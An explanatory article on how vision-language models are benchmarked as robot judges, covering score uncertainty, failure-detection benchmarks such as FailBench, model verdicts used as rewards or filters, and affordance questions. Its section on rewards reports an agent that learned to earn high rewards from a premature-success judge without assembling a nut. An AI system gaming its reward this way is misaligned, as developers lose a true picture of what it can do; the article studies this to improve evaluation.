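Averaging five runs removes much of the randomness in the model's replies, but the score still depends on the same 100 questions. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) lists scores for ten models of late 2026 on spatial reasoning questions, usually 20 or 50 from each source, with a ± figure beside each score. On 20 questions from BOP-ASK, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 95.0 ± 0.0. The ± evidently measures how much the score varied between runs, and the model got 19 of 20 every time. Wilson's interval for 19 out of 20 is 76% to 99%. The ± figures are worth printing, but a reader who takes them for the whole uncertainty will be far too confident.

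### Whether one model beat another

A gap between two models has a wider margin than either score, because both scores are uncertain. The squared errors add up:

margin of the gap = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

On BridgeData V2, Cosmos-Reason1-7B scored 58.8% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model NVIDIA started from, scored 38.0%. The difference is 20.8 points with a margin of error of 13.6, so NVIDIA's training clearly helped on this subset, probably by between 7 and 34 points.

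On RoboFail the same two models scored 60.0% and 57.6%. The gap is 2.4 points and the margin is again 13.6, so the result is consistent with anything from an 11-point loss to a 16-point gain. The larger pair's scores, 66.2% and 64.0%, are similarly inconclusive. A gain on RoboFail would have been the most informative because NVIDIA kept that source out of training, but 100 questions are too few to detect a modest one.

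The averages are steadier because they draw on all six subsets. Cosmos-Reason1-7B scores 11.1 points above its starting point, with a margin of error of about five points, so the gap is real. NVIDIA's project page prints "+11.1" beside the score, and a note on the neighbouring table describes such figures as gains over the next-best model. That is wrong for this figure, because the best outside model, o1, trails Cosmos-Reason1-7B by 7.3 points. o1, Nemotron-H-56B and GPT-4o are within 1.2 points of each other, so the table can't be used to rank them.

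The largest gaps in a table can be due to chance. Seven models make 21 pairs, which gives 126 comparisons across six subsets. If all seven models were equally good, about six of those gaps would still pass a 5% significance test.

McNemar's test is a better way to compare two models, because they answer the same questions. It leaves out questions that both models get right or both get wrong, since these don't show which model is better. It then checks whether the questions that exactly one model gets right are split between the two more unevenly than coin tosses would be. Suppose two models score 63% and 57% on the same 100 questions. If the better one gets everything right that the other does, plus six more, the split is 6 to 0, and coin tosses would be at least that uneven only 3% of the time. If the split is 20 to 14, the published percentages are the same, but coin tosses would be at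 least that uneven roughly 40% of the time.

Navasardyan and colleagues used the test to check whether Gemini 3 Flash judges robot attempts better when it also sees a close-up of the part of the picture that decides the answer. Over 2,166 recordings, the close-up corrected 223 wrong answers and spoiled 160 right ones, a gain of just under three points. If the close-up were equally likely to correct or spoil an answer, a split this uneven would occur about 15 times in 10,000, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. On the 100 recordings from one source, RoboArena, the close-up corrected 12 answers and spoiled 5. That gain is larger, at seven points, but chance alone would produce a split this uneven about one time in seven.

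This test requires each model's answer to each question. NVIDIA's 2025 table has only percentages, so nobody can run the test on it. A developer can publish the answers as a small file next to the results.

### Scores of 2026 models

*Cosmos 3*, from June 2026, has scores for 16 newer models on NVIDIA's embodied reasoning benchmark. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.1% and its Gemma-4-31B 54.3%, while Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B scored 61.3%. NVIDIA's own models scored much higher, at 74.9% for Cosmos-Reason2 32B and 74.1% for Cosmos 3 Super. The lowest score, 38.0% for Gemma-4 E2B, is not far above guessing.

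NVIDIA's best two models lead the best outside models by about 13 points, well beyond the margin of error. But NVIDIA trained the first model in this series on five of the benchmark's six sources, and the later ones may have the same advantage. Gemini 3.1 Pro beats both of them on the general tests in the same table, so they are not stronger overall. The gap of 0.8 points between the two NVIDIA models is about five questions out of 610, which is too small to show that one is better, even though the table puts the best score in each row in bold.

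Progress since 2025 is harder to judge. The best general model's score rose from o1's 54.5% to about 61%, and that gain is only slightly larger than its margin of error of five to six points. NVIDIA also ran the 2026 tests with VLMEvalKit, a public evaluation program, and a change in the instructions or in how a program reads answer letters can be enough to change a score. *Cosmos 3* gives only one overall score per model, so a reader can't tell whether the new models improved at yes/no questions about completion or at choosing the next step.

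### Human scores

NVIDIA's 2025 and 2026 tables don't include human scores, so nobody knows the highest score a careful viewer could get. It may well be below 100%, because some answer keys are probably wrong or debatable. If careful people matched the key on 76% of the questions, Cosmos-Reason2's 74.9% would already be close to the ceiling, and a higher score would mostly reflect knowledge of the question writers' habits. If people matched it on 97%, the model would still be 22 percentage points behind them.

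To measure how often people agree with the answer key, three or four people who had no part in writing the questions could answer all 610 in a few days. Where most of them choose the same wrong option, the key is probably at fault, and the benchmark's makers can correct it. Navasardyan and colleagues did part of this when they inspected about a quarter of their recordings by hand and replaced any with a wrong or ambiguous label, but they did not report how often people agree with the remaining labels. It would also help to have people answer twice, once from the full video and once from the few frames per second that the model receives. Any drop in accuracy would show how much of the model's error comes from missing frames, which better reasoning could not fix.

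## Was the task completed?

In a benchmark that gives human scores for judging whether a task was completed, people with a background in robotics got more than a quarter of the answers wrong, even though this seems the easiest of the three judgements to mark (a cup, for example, is either in the sink or it isn't). The best models of 2026 misjudge about one attempt in four or five when the footage comes from many different robots and laboratories.

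### What the question asks

*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) counts a task as completed only if the robot has carried out the instruction by the end of the attempt. A dropped object, a wrong placement, an unfinished attempt and the wrong task all count as failures. Several related questions use the same recordings, and a model can do well on one and poorly on another.

Progress estimation measures how far the robot got. *RoboReward* (2026) describes models that rate an attempt from 1 to 5, where 5 means complete. If the task is to put a cup in the sink, a robot that stops at the sink's edge has made a lot of progress but has not completed the task. Progress also differs from the probability of success. A 0.5 from Chen's model means it is uncertain whether the robot finished, not that the robot got halfway.

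Another question is why an attempt failed. *REFLECT* (2023) presents a system that turns a robot's sensor readings into a written summary, then has a language model explain the failure so that a planner can correct it. *RoboFAC* (2025) sorts failures into six types. The human scores below show that it is easier to tell that an attempt failed than to tell why.

A robot's plan can also be wrong before anything moves. *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) presents one model that checks both plans and their execution. To check a plan, the model receives the instruction, the proposed steps and a picture of the scene before the robot acts. To check execution, it receives the description of one step and pictures from before and after it. In their tests, Guardian caught 85% of bad plans and 76% of failed steps. Navasardyan and colleagues complain that published scores usually combine planning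 and execution, which averages a nearly solved problem with an unsolved one.

Finally, some programs monitor a robot while it works. In *RAFAIL*, Schneider, Welte and Rayyes (2026) trained one on successful demonstrations only. It learns how the gripper should relate to the object, and the object to its target, and raises an alarm when the relationship looks abnormal. Its balanced accuracy on three real tasks was 73.4%. Such a monitor can stop a robot before it spills something, but an abnormal moment doesn't always mean the task will fail, because the robot may recover.

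### Four hard cases

Suppose a robot has to insert a peg into a hole and the peg stops a millimetre short. Under the rule, the task is clearly not complete, but a camera across the table records almost the same picture as it would if the peg were fully inserted.

A gripper that closes without touching the cup is similar, except that the failure usually becomes clear in the next second, when the arm goes up and the cup stays where it was. A clip for the subtask "grasp the cup" therefore has to run a little past the moment the gripper closes.

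A problem with Chen's rule itself is that it counts goals reached by accident. If a robot misses a cube and then knocks it into the bin with its elbow, the rule counts a success, as does a simulator that only checks whether the cube is in the bin. That would satisfy someone who just needs cubes in bins, but not a developer who wants to know whether the robot can pick things up. If she adds the clip to the training data, she teaches the robot to knock cubes in with its elbow.

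If a robot puts a cup in place and then knocks it over, the attempt has failed. But if a question asks whether the robot completed the step "put the cup on the table", the answer is yes when the step ends and no a few seconds later. Fumbles that the robot corrects are also treated inconsistently. One source in FailBench, the benchmark that Navasardyan and colleagues assembled, has a label for every frame, and an episode counts as a failure if any frame is abnormal. A robot that slipped and recovered would fail there but pass under Chen's rule.

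Benchmark makers often leave out borderline attempts. FailBench omits attempts labeled "suboptimal" in one source, clips rated 4 out of 5 in another, and clips labeled as partial progress in a third. This makes the labels more reliable, but it also makes the test easier than supervising a robot, because a supervisor can't skip borderline attempts. Such attempts are not rare. Chen had one person label 200 videos that hobbyists and researchers had posted publicly, and 65 were too ambiguous to call.

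### Yes/no questions in three benchmarks

Sermanet and colleagues repeatedly asked a model RoboVQA's "satisfied?" question as a video played, for example to check whether a purple marker had been put on the table. The answer should change from no to yes once the marker is down, and then stay yes. Ignoring low-confidence answers made the detection more accurate. Across all their question types, models given video made 19% fewer errors on average than models given a single image.

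Besides yes/no questions from RoboVQA, NVIDIA's benchmark has 100 harder, handwritten questions based on RoboFail, the collection of failed robot attempts that accompanies *REFLECT*. These target cases where a model has to notice a small detail, remember the whole clip or infer a physical obstacle. Seven models from early 2025 scored 72% to 84% on the RoboVQA questions and 58% to 67% on the RoboFail questions. NVIDIA does not report separate scores for task completion, so it is unclear how much those questions contribute to the drop.

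Pacaud and colleagues used both collections to ask only whether single steps succeeded or failed, and the gap nearly disappeared. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 80% right on 153 RoboFail steps and 79% on 357 RoboVQA steps, while Guardian got 86% and 85%. NVIDIA's RoboFail items are therefore probably difficult more because of the questions than because of the recordings.

An annotator also read Guardian's written reasoning for 100 steps or plans from each collection and traced every wrong answer to its first mistake. A false description of the pictures came first in 93% of the errors on RoboVQA and 68% on RoboFail, and the reasoning that followed was usually consistent with that description.

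*RoboBench* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,192 yes/no questions about whether a subtask is complete, with about eight images per question. People also answered a sample of them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four groups of questions.

| | Explicit instructions | Single-arm robots | Materials of objects | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 74.3 | 71.4 | 71.2 | 69.8 |
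| GPT-5 | 73.0 | 75.8 | 62.8 | 63.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.5 | 71.7 | 70.0 | 68.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3 | 64.6 | 67.7 | 65.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.5 | 65.1 | 63.0 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.5 | 61.6 | 55.5 | 56.1 |
| RoboBrain 2.0 7B | 52.5 | 54.0 | 49.0 | 48.8 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scores within two points of people in every column, and GPT-5 scores higher than people on single-arm robots. This is weak evidence of superhuman judgement, because 72% is not far above guessing on a yes/no question. The low human scores are more surprising than the models' scores, and may be partly due to how the answer key was made. A Gemini model marked when each step in a video began and ended, and people corrected its work. If a mark is half a second off, the last image shows a gripper that has not quite let go, and a careful viewer can disagree with the key. Luo and colleagues also removed questions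 that every model got right, which lowers all the scores. The last column is a weak basis for ranking because its scores differ in steps of 2.4 points, which implies only about 41 questions.

RoboBench has a separate multiple-choice test on what went wrong. For execution errors, experts labelled failed attempts by real robot policies with causes such as a misplaced gripper, a premature release or an overshoot. People chose the right cause 47.3% of the time. Most models scored between 15% and 27%, and the best, RoboBrain 2.5 4B, scored 43.7%. Even specialists struggle to tell whether a gripper is in the wrong place or at the wrong angle.

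People and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 80.7% on planning errors. Luo and colleagues created these errors by altering correct plans, for example by deleting or reordering steps, so a model can find many of them by reading the plan.

### FailBench: fourteen sources and thirteen detectors

Each of the tests above uses one or two collections, so a model's score may depend on a particular robot, camera or set of labels. Navasardyan and colleagues designed FailBench, from September 2026, to avoid this. They looked at about 30 public collections and kept 14 in which somebody had already recorded whether each attempt succeeded. Six of the real-world sources were made for other purposes, such as comparing policies. FailBench contains 2,197 attempts, 1,176 of them failures, each with an instruction, images or video and a label.

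The table lists the sources. The last column gives the highest balanced accuracy that any detector reached, where 0.50 is chance.

| Source | What it contains | How the failures arose | Attempts | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RH20T | Remote-controlled arms, many skills | Natural | 300 | 0.71 |
| ArmnetBench | Low-cost arms stacking, clipping, folding | Natural | 300 | 0.78 |
| RoboMeterSim | Simulated arms | Natural | 300 | 0.83 |
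| SimplerEnv | Simulated arms | Natural | 300 | 0.79 |
| BotFails | Kitchen-style tasks | Staged | 144 | 0.75 |
| UR5-Fail | Picking, placing and pushing | Natural | 139 | 0.84 |
| REASSEMBLE | Assembly on a task board | Natural | 124 | 0.60 |
| RoboMeter | Five robot set-ups at three universities | Undocumented | 120 | 0.83 |
| BridgeData V2-Fail | Household scenes | Synthetic | 100 | 0.85 |
| RoboArena | Policies compared across laboratories | Natural | 100 | 0.73 |
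| RoboReward | Clips with quality ratings | Synthetic | 100 | 0.86 |
| PhAIL | Moving items from bin to bin | Natural | 80 | 0.89 |
| RoboFAC | Real-robot part of the collection | Staged | 60 | 0.95 |
| RoboFail | Household kitchen tasks | Staged | 30 | Failures only |

The 13 detectors are six general models, two models trained for robotics and five trained specifically to judge robot attempts. Averaged over the sources, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.77, Gemma-4-31B scored 0.75, and GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL-8B both scored 0.69. Every specialised detector scored below every general model except the smallest.

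Navasardyan and colleagues then tested each specialised detector against the general model that its makers had started from, with the same prompt and images.

| Specialised detector | Its score | Score of its base model |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.619 | 0.675 |
| ViFailback-8B | 0.587 | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC-7B | 0.514 | 0.555 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | 0.503 | 0.506 |

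None of the detectors gained from its training, although the differences for Guardian and FailSense are too small to be meaningful. Some of these detectors had much better published scores. RoboFAC-7B had a reported accuracy of 80.6%, but 79.7% of the attempts in its test set were failures. On FailBench's balanced sample of the same collection, it labelled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures. Navasardyan and colleagues calculated that the same behaviour would give 81.1% accuracy at the original proportion of failures, which is close to the published figure.

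Detectors averaged 0.52 on REASSEMBLE, in which a person steers an arm to fit parts into a board, and none scored above 0.60. They did well when they could tell the outcome from which object had moved and where, but badly when it depended on whether two things were touching. Navasardyan and colleagues are cautious about this explanation because it comes from reading a small share of the errors without a fixed procedure. They mention that assembly may also require knowledge of the particular board.

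The error analysis is still the most useful part of the study. Most of it concerns Gemma-4-31B, whose reasoning can be inspected. The model's reasoning often mentioned the doubtful point, but its answer was still "success". After a failed attempt at stacking, it wrote "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No." In another case, its reasoning raised the question of whether a toy was in a drawer or only at the opening, but never resolved it. The model counted a bolt as inserted after the robot had carried it to the hole and turned it halfway. In another recording, an apple fell on the way to a bowl and appeared in no later frame, but the model's own check reported that the apple was clearly visible in the bowl. In these cases the model mistook failure for success, and a detector that assumes success unless failure is proved will make this error whenever the images are unclear.

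Gemma's reasoning averaged 1,868 characters when its answer was wrong and 1,464 when it was right. The errors therefore did not come from reasoning less on hard clips. But hard clips probably cause both the longer reasoning and the errors, so the comparison doesn't show whether more reasoning on the same clip would help or hurt.

Voting and cropping each helped a little. A majority vote of the three strongest detectors reached 0.78 overall but only 0.55 on assembly, at about three times the cost. For cropping, a model is given four frames and the instruction, but not the outcome, and draws a box around the region that should show whether the task was completed. The detector then gets only that region from fixed cameras, but the full picture from moving ones such as a wrist camera. With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, cropping raised the average from 0.773 to 0.797.

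Cropping raised the score most on SimplerEnv, by nearly 11 points, where the object that matters is small in a wide scene. The score fell by about 4 points on PhAIL and BridgeData V2-Fail, and rose only from 0.567 to 0.591 on assembly. With Gemma as the detector, blacking out everything outside the box worked almost as well as cropping, and enlarging the crop worked worse. Cropping seems to help by removing distractions, and it adds no detail about whether a peg is in its hole.

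### One robot or many

A month after FailBench, Chen released RoboJev-27B, an open model trained on 52,598 recorded episodes. Its input is an instruction, ten frames from the main camera and the last frame from any other camera, and its output is the probability that the robot succeeded. On 268 held-out episodes of the SO-101, a low-cost robot arm, its balanced accuracy was 95.2%, and FailBench's 0.77 seems pessimistic by comparison. Chen also tested it on 459 episodes from laboratories and robots that were not in its robot training data.

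| Model | SO-101 episodes | Unseen laboratories and robots |
|---|---|---|
| RoboJev-27B | 95.2 | 78.2 |
| JEV-27B-VL (its base model) | 88.1 | 79.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3 | 77.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8 | 79.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9 | 73.9 |

The last three models received only four frames, so their scores are not strictly comparable with those of the first two. Still, Chen's training added seven points on the SO-101 and nothing elsewhere. The base model's lead of about one point on unseen robots is within the margin of error. The 95.2% is also high because these SO-101 episodes are easier, since general models get more than 90% of them right too.

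The held-out episodes also resemble the training data more than the term "held out" suggests. Chen kept whole recording sessions out of training, but some of the training sessions took place in the same physical setting as held-out ones, and six of the eight tasks were in the training data. On the 80 episodes of the two unseen tasks, RoboJev scored 92.5%, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both scored 96.3%.

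The SO-101 episodes come from ArmnetBench. FailBench also includes ArmnetBench, and the best score on it there was 0.78. Newer models explain part of this gap, but the choice of attempts probably matters too. Chen's episodes come from seven policies, some presumably weak. Navasardyan and colleagues kept only the attempts of the most successful policy, and a good policy tends to narrowly miss success when it fails. If so, verifying completion will get harder as robots improve, because the obvious failures will disappear first.

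### Natural, staged and synthetic failures

Robot datasets contain few failures. Developers who need them can wait for robots or operators to fail naturally, have people or scripts fail on purpose, or turn a successful recording into a failure. About three quarters of FailBench's attempts come from sources with natural failures.

Natural failures are realistic but slow to collect. REASSEMBLE, for example, has 516 in about 4,550 recorded actions. One kind of failure can also dominate. Of the 67 PhAIL failures in FailBench, 61 are attempts that ran out of time, so a detector may be able to recognise many of them because little has happened by the end.

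Researchers who stage failures can choose which ones occur. The RoboFAC collection has 8,960 failures in simulation, 480 on real robots, and 1,282 successes, so 88% of its recordings are failures. A model trained on such a mix can do well by answering "failure" nearly every time, and RoboFAC-7B does answer this way.

Synthetic failures are the easiest to produce, and Pacaud and colleagues used them to build a training set of more than 36,000 examples. In simulation they altered one movement so that the gripper stayed open, narrowly missed the object, took the wrong one or put the right one in the wrong place. They could not alter the movements in real recordings, so in some examples they used a language model to change the instruction so that it no longer matched what the robot had done. In others they replaced the "after" picture with a copy of the "before" picture, to represent a robot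 that had made no progress.

With this method, two identical pictures always mean failure, so a program that compares files could answer correctly without any knowledge of robots. A real robot that achieves nothing still moves its arm, so its pictures would rarely be identical. Guardian caught 96% of these no-progress failures but only 61% of the cases in which the robot had put the right object in the wrong place or state, which are closer to what goes wrong in a kitchen.

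Making failures by changing the instruction leaves a subtler trace. In *I-FailSense*, Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) made all their failures this way, pairing a successful recording with a different instruction of the same kind, such as "lift the blue block" for a robot that lifts the red one. This is a good test of whether a model connects words with pictures, and their detector got 90% right on simulated data of this type. But the robot always moves competently in these recordings, so they never show a slipped grasp. A model trained only on them can learn that failure means a mismatch between the instruction and the object.

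Grislain and colleagues report that their detector also recognised slips and bad grasps in another simulator and, after some further training, judged 74% of real recordings correctly. In FailBench, the version trained only on their first simulator scored 0.50.

Detectors can do better on familiar data because of its format, not only because of traces of how its failures were constructed. Guardian nearly ties with its base model only when the test includes BridgeData V2-Fail and UR5-Fail, two sources from the team that built Guardian. Without them, it trails 0.596 to 0.639. The failures in UR5-Fail are natural, so they contain no traces of construction. However, these two sources are the only ones in FailBench that supply pictures from before and after the attempt, the format Guardian was trained on, instead of video. Testing a detector on recordings that differ in format as well as in robot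 would better show whether it has learned to recognise failure.

### When the verdict becomes a reward, a filter or a score

A single robot-learning experiment can produce thousands of attempts, and watching them all takes a lot of time. Developers therefore let a model decide which ones succeeded and often treat its judgments as correct. Navasardyan and colleagues cite WorldGym, a system for testing robot policies in generated video. Its developers measured GPT-4o's balanced accuracy at 0.89 on one set of robot recordings, then used the model to judge generated ones. In FailBench, GPT-4o's score ranges from 0.54 to 0.85 depending on the source.

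Errors in judging task completion add up quickly when a model filters training data. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 attempts and succeeds in 100, and a model judges 77% of the successes and 77% of the failures correctly. It accepts 77 successes and 207 failures. If the developer trains the next policy on these 284 attempts, nearly three quarters of the training examples are failures. This share grows as success becomes rarer, and success is rarest when a robot is learning something new.

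The same model distorts evaluation. If *r* is the true success rate, *a* the model's accuracy on successes and *b* its accuracy on failures, then

measured success rate = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × (1 − *b*)

The robot in the example would get a measured success rate of 28% instead of 10%. A robot that succeeds half the time would get 50%, so the true gap of 40 points would shrink to about 22. This happens because the formula multiplies every gap by *a* + *b* − 1, which is twice the balanced accuracy minus one. At a balanced accuracy of 0.60, the best result on assembly, a 40-point gap would shrink to 8. A developer who knows *a* and *b* can correct for this only if both values are the same for the two robots, which they won't be if one robot fails by missing the object and the other by stopping just short.

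Errors do the most damage when the verdict is used as a reward. In reinforcement learning, a program tries many behaviours and repeats those that earn the most reward, so it tends to learn whatever the judge accepts. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a nut-assembly task in which a vision-language model gave the reward and sometimes reported success too early. The agent learned to collect high rewards without ever assembling the nut. A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of recordings can't predict this, because training changes the recordings that the judge has to assess.

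*SOLE-R1* (2026) compares the success that a judging model perceives with true success. When general models such as GPT-5 and Gemini gave the reward, training mostly failed because perceived success was high and true success low. The paper's own model, built to give rewards, more often failed because its rewards were too flat or noisy to learn from, even though it recognised that the robot had not succeeded. All the models missed brief events, misread partly hidden objects, and gave credit when the gripper was only near the object or lined up with it.

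Models made for robotics also make mistakes of this kind. *RoboReward* gives examples from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, an earlier version of Google DeepMind's planning model. The model gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that ended with a toy monkey held above a towel instead of on it, and 2 out of 5 to one in which the robot had fully opened a drawer. If such scores are used as rewards, the first mistake reinforces the wrong behaviour and the second weakens the signal for the right one.

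A robot can also use the verdict to decide whether to try again. Pacaud and colleagues tested this on a real arm with three tasks, such as putting food in a box, and allowed up to three retries. In half of the episodes a person interfered, for instance by moving an object.

| Who checks the robot's work | Undisturbed episodes | Episodes with interference |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
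| InternVL3-8B without failure training | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
| Guardian (InternVL3-8B with failure training) | 44 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

The untrained checker helped when there were many errors to correct and seems to have done harm when there were few, presumably by rejecting steps that had worked. Guardian helped in both cases. The two models score almost the same on average in FailBench, so a developer should evaluate a checker on the robot it will supervise.

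### What a camera cannot show

Some failures can't be seen in a video at any resolution, such as a screw that is in its hole but loose, or a plug that is in its socket but not making a connection. People check these things by touch or sound. Four of FailBench's sources recorded force or audio, but none of the detectors used those recordings, so nobody knows how much easier assembly would be to judge with them. The system in *REFLECT* does combine several kinds of sensor data.

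Some failures are visible only from certain camera angles. In one UR5-Fail recording, the grapes seem to be between the gripper's jaws in the first camera's view, but the other two views show them on the table. Gemma received all three views and answered "success". More cameras help on average, though. When Pacaud and colleagues gave Guardian several views as separate images, its accuracy on execution rose from 72% to 83%, while its accuracy on plans hardly changed.

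RoboJev was clearly worse at separating successes from failures on unseen robots when given only the last frame from each camera instead of ten frames. Ten frames can still miss a spill or a brief slip, and a video that stops too early doesn't show whether the task was completed.

A yes/no question forces a verdict in all these cases, and a model that leans toward "success" will give one. Adding "can't tell from the recording" as a third option would let a benchmark measure how well a model identifies recordings that don't settle the matter. Chen's 65 ambiguous clips would be a natural place to start. That answer would also be useful on a working robot, which, unlike someone watching a recording, can move the camera or gently pull the peg to check.

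## Is the action possible?

When a question asks whether an action is possible, there may be no outcome to check the answer against, because the robot may never have tried the action. Questions about task completion are about an attempt the robot has already made, and the recording may show how it ended. Benchmark makers also use "affordance", the usual word for whether an action is possible, in at least three ways, and a model that does well on one kind of affordance question may do badly on another.

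### From psychology to robot planning

The term "affordance" comes from psychology. In *The Theory of Affordances*, a 1979 book chapter, James J. Gibson used it for whatever an environment offers an animal, "either for good or ill". A surface affords sitting, for example, if it is level, flat, rigid, large enough and about knee-high. A child's knees are lower than an adult's, so the same bench can afford sitting to one and not to the other. Likewise, a five-inch cube affords grasping to a human hand, but a ten-inch cube is too wide.

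An affordance in this sense is a fact about a body and its surroundings together. It exists whether or not anybody acts on it, and Gibson suggests that the environment may offer many things that no animal has yet used. The chapter's most radical claim is that animals see affordances directly, so that a seat looks like something to sit on. Asking a model what is possible in a video relies on a weaker version of this claim, that the facts that determine the answer are visible.

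Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, turned affordance into a number that a robot could use. Their system, SayCan, controlled a wheeled robot with one arm in an office kitchen. The robot had a fixed list of skills, such as "find a sponge" and "pick up the sponge". For each skill, a language model estimated how likely it was to be a useful next step toward the user's request. A second model estimated from the camera image how likely the robot was to succeed at the skill at that moment. The system multiplied the two estimates:

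score of a skill = P(useful | request) × P(success | current situation)

It carried out the highest-scoring skill, added that skill to the list of steps so far and scored every skill again, until "done" scored highest. The multiplication assumes that a skill that fails never helps with the request.

Suppose somebody has spilled a drink and there is no sponge in view. The language model might assign a probability of 0.6 to "pick up the sponge" and 0.3 to "find a sponge". If the robot's chances of success are 0.05 and 0.9, multiplying each pair gives scores of 0.03 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge.

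The estimate of success comes from reinforcement learning. Ahn and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for any other. A program that learns to predict its average reward therefore also learns to predict its probability of success. In SayCan, "possible" refers to how likely this robot is to succeed if it tries this skill now.

Across 101 requests in a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills 84% of the time, compared with 67% without its success estimates. The difference was largest for 11 requests that began partway through a job, such as putting a can of Coke on the counter when the robot might already be holding it. SayCan planned seven of these correctly with the estimates and two without. Another variant, in which the language model wrote a plan freely and software matched each step to the nearest skill, reached 74%, but the difference between it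 and SayCan is about as large as the margin of error. Ahn and colleagues traced 35% of SayCan's errors to wrong estimates of what was possible and the rest to the language model.

SayCan has to score every skill on its list, which is practical in a kitchen with 15 objects. Sermanet and colleagues tried SayCan on the much more varied errands in RoboVQA, using a model trained on RoboVQA's affordance questions to judge what was possible. This took about 30,000 affordance checks and more than 150 hours, and a person still had to correct 98.8% of the planned steps. A small video model that wrote the next step directly needed correction 44% of the time and took about a second. Most planners now also write the next step directly, without scoring each candidate's feasibility separately, which is one reason to test whether the planner itself can judge what is possible.

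### Whether, which and where

Suppose a mug is on a table in front of a robot. A benchmark could test whether the robot can pick up the mug, which actions the robot could take, or where on the mug the gripper should close. The published tests use the word "affordance" for all three.

| Question | Form of the answer | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Can the robot pick up the mug now? | An option from a list, usually yes or no | Cosmos-Reason1, RoboVQA, RoboInter-VQA |
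| What can the robot do now? | Free text | RoboVQA, RoboInter-VQA |
| Where should the robot take hold of the mug? | A point, a path or a place to stand | RoboBench, RoboAfford-Eval |

*Cosmos-Reason1* also uses "affordance" more loosely in its list of physical common sense than in its benchmark. In the list, the word covers any understanding of how people, animals or robots interact with objects.

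Like RoboVQA, Li and colleagues' question set *RoboInter-VQA* has both yes/no and open affordance questions. A model can answer an open question correctly without learning much from the video. For example, "Turn to the right" is one of RoboVQA's labelled steps, and almost any robot can turn to the right at almost any time. An open question is informative only if the marker also checks which possible actions the model left out, or whether the actions it lists are relevant to the task.

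RoboAfford-Eval tests whether a model can find the right object, the part of it to hold and free space in which to put something down, all of which matter for moving the robot. The paper introducing it also presents a training set of about 870,000 images, on the grounds that vision-language models plan well but often can't identify exactly where a robot should act. Finding free space comes close to judging whether an action is possible, because a robot can't put a plate where there is no room for it, but finding a mug's handle doesn't show whether the robot can reach it.

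### What the RoboBench scores measure

RoboBench, by Luo and colleagues, has 394 multiple-choice questions labelled "affordance prediction". The model receives an instruction and a picture, and chooses a contact point for the gripper, a path for a movement such as opening a drawer, or a position for the robot's base. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | Contact point | Path | Base position | Average |
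|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86.1 | 80.0 | 81.9 | 82.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.3 | 77.9 | 96.9 | 85.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 61.1 | 93.9 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 53.7 | 62.4 | 79.6 | 65.3 |
| RoboBrain 2.5 4B | 50.3 | 21.5 | 72.5 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.2 | 36.9 | 58.2 | 46.4 |
| GPT-5.4 without images | 23.8 | 27.5 | 25.5 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 23.8 | 17.5 | 22.5 | 21.2 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro has a higher average than people only because of the questions about base position. It scored slightly lower than people on both contact points and paths. The percentages fit a test with 147 questions about contact points, 149 about paths and 98 about base position. On the first two types combined, Gemini 3.1 Pro got about 80% right and people about 83%. The average gives each type equal weight, so the 98 base-position questions, which were the easiest for the model, count for a third of its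 score.

GPT-5.4 scored 25.6% without images, about chance for four options, and 46.4% with them, so the questions do depend on the picture. They may not always test an understanding of action, though. If three of the four contact points lie beside an apple and one lies on it, a model that can find the apple will answer correctly even if it cannot predict how a gripper would hold it.

All of these questions assume that the action is possible, so none of them tests whether it is. A drawer's handle has a best place to grip even if the drawer is locked, so a model could get all 394 right and still send a robot to pull at a locked drawer. The questions about base positions come closest to testing feasibility, since a robot that stops in the wrong place may be unable to reach the object, but the model only has to choose the best of the positions offered. Adding the option "the robot can't do this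 from any of these positions", and making it correct in some questions, would make RoboBench test feasibility as well.

### Answer keys for actions nobody tried

Suppose a recording shows a robot opening a cupboard and then putting a mug inside. If the question writer ends the clip as soon as the door is open, "put the mug in the cupboard" is clearly possible, because the robot went on to do it. The recording provides no such evidence for actions the robot didn't try, such as closing the cupboard or wiping the shelf, though it probably could have done them. A failed attempt doesn't prove that an action is impossible either, because a robot that misses a mug may well grasp it on the next try. One recording can therefore prove that an action was possible but almost never that it was impossible, so someone has to infer nearly every "no" in the answer key.

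The easiest way to write a question about an impossible action is to pair a clip with an instruction from elsewhere. If the clip shows a desk with some pens on it and the instruction is "close the fridge", the answer is no because there is no fridge. According to *Cosmos-Reason1*, the impossible actions in RoboVQA are instructions that are irrelevant or do not match the scene. Software can produce these questions in bulk, but some of the borrowed actions will happen to be possible. For example, "grab the tissue", another of RoboVQA's labelled steps, could be possible in a clip of an office desk, since many have a box of tissues on them.

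A model can answer most of the remaining questions by checking whether the named object is in view. Ahn and colleagues used an object detector for this check in a public demonstration of SayCan, in which a robot arm moves coloured blocks into bowls, because they had no success estimates for that arm. The shortcut works on a table where nothing is in the way. It is also useful for a planner, since the most basic mistake a language model makes is to propose using something that isn't there. But a model that passes this check has shown only that it can recognise objects and match them to words.

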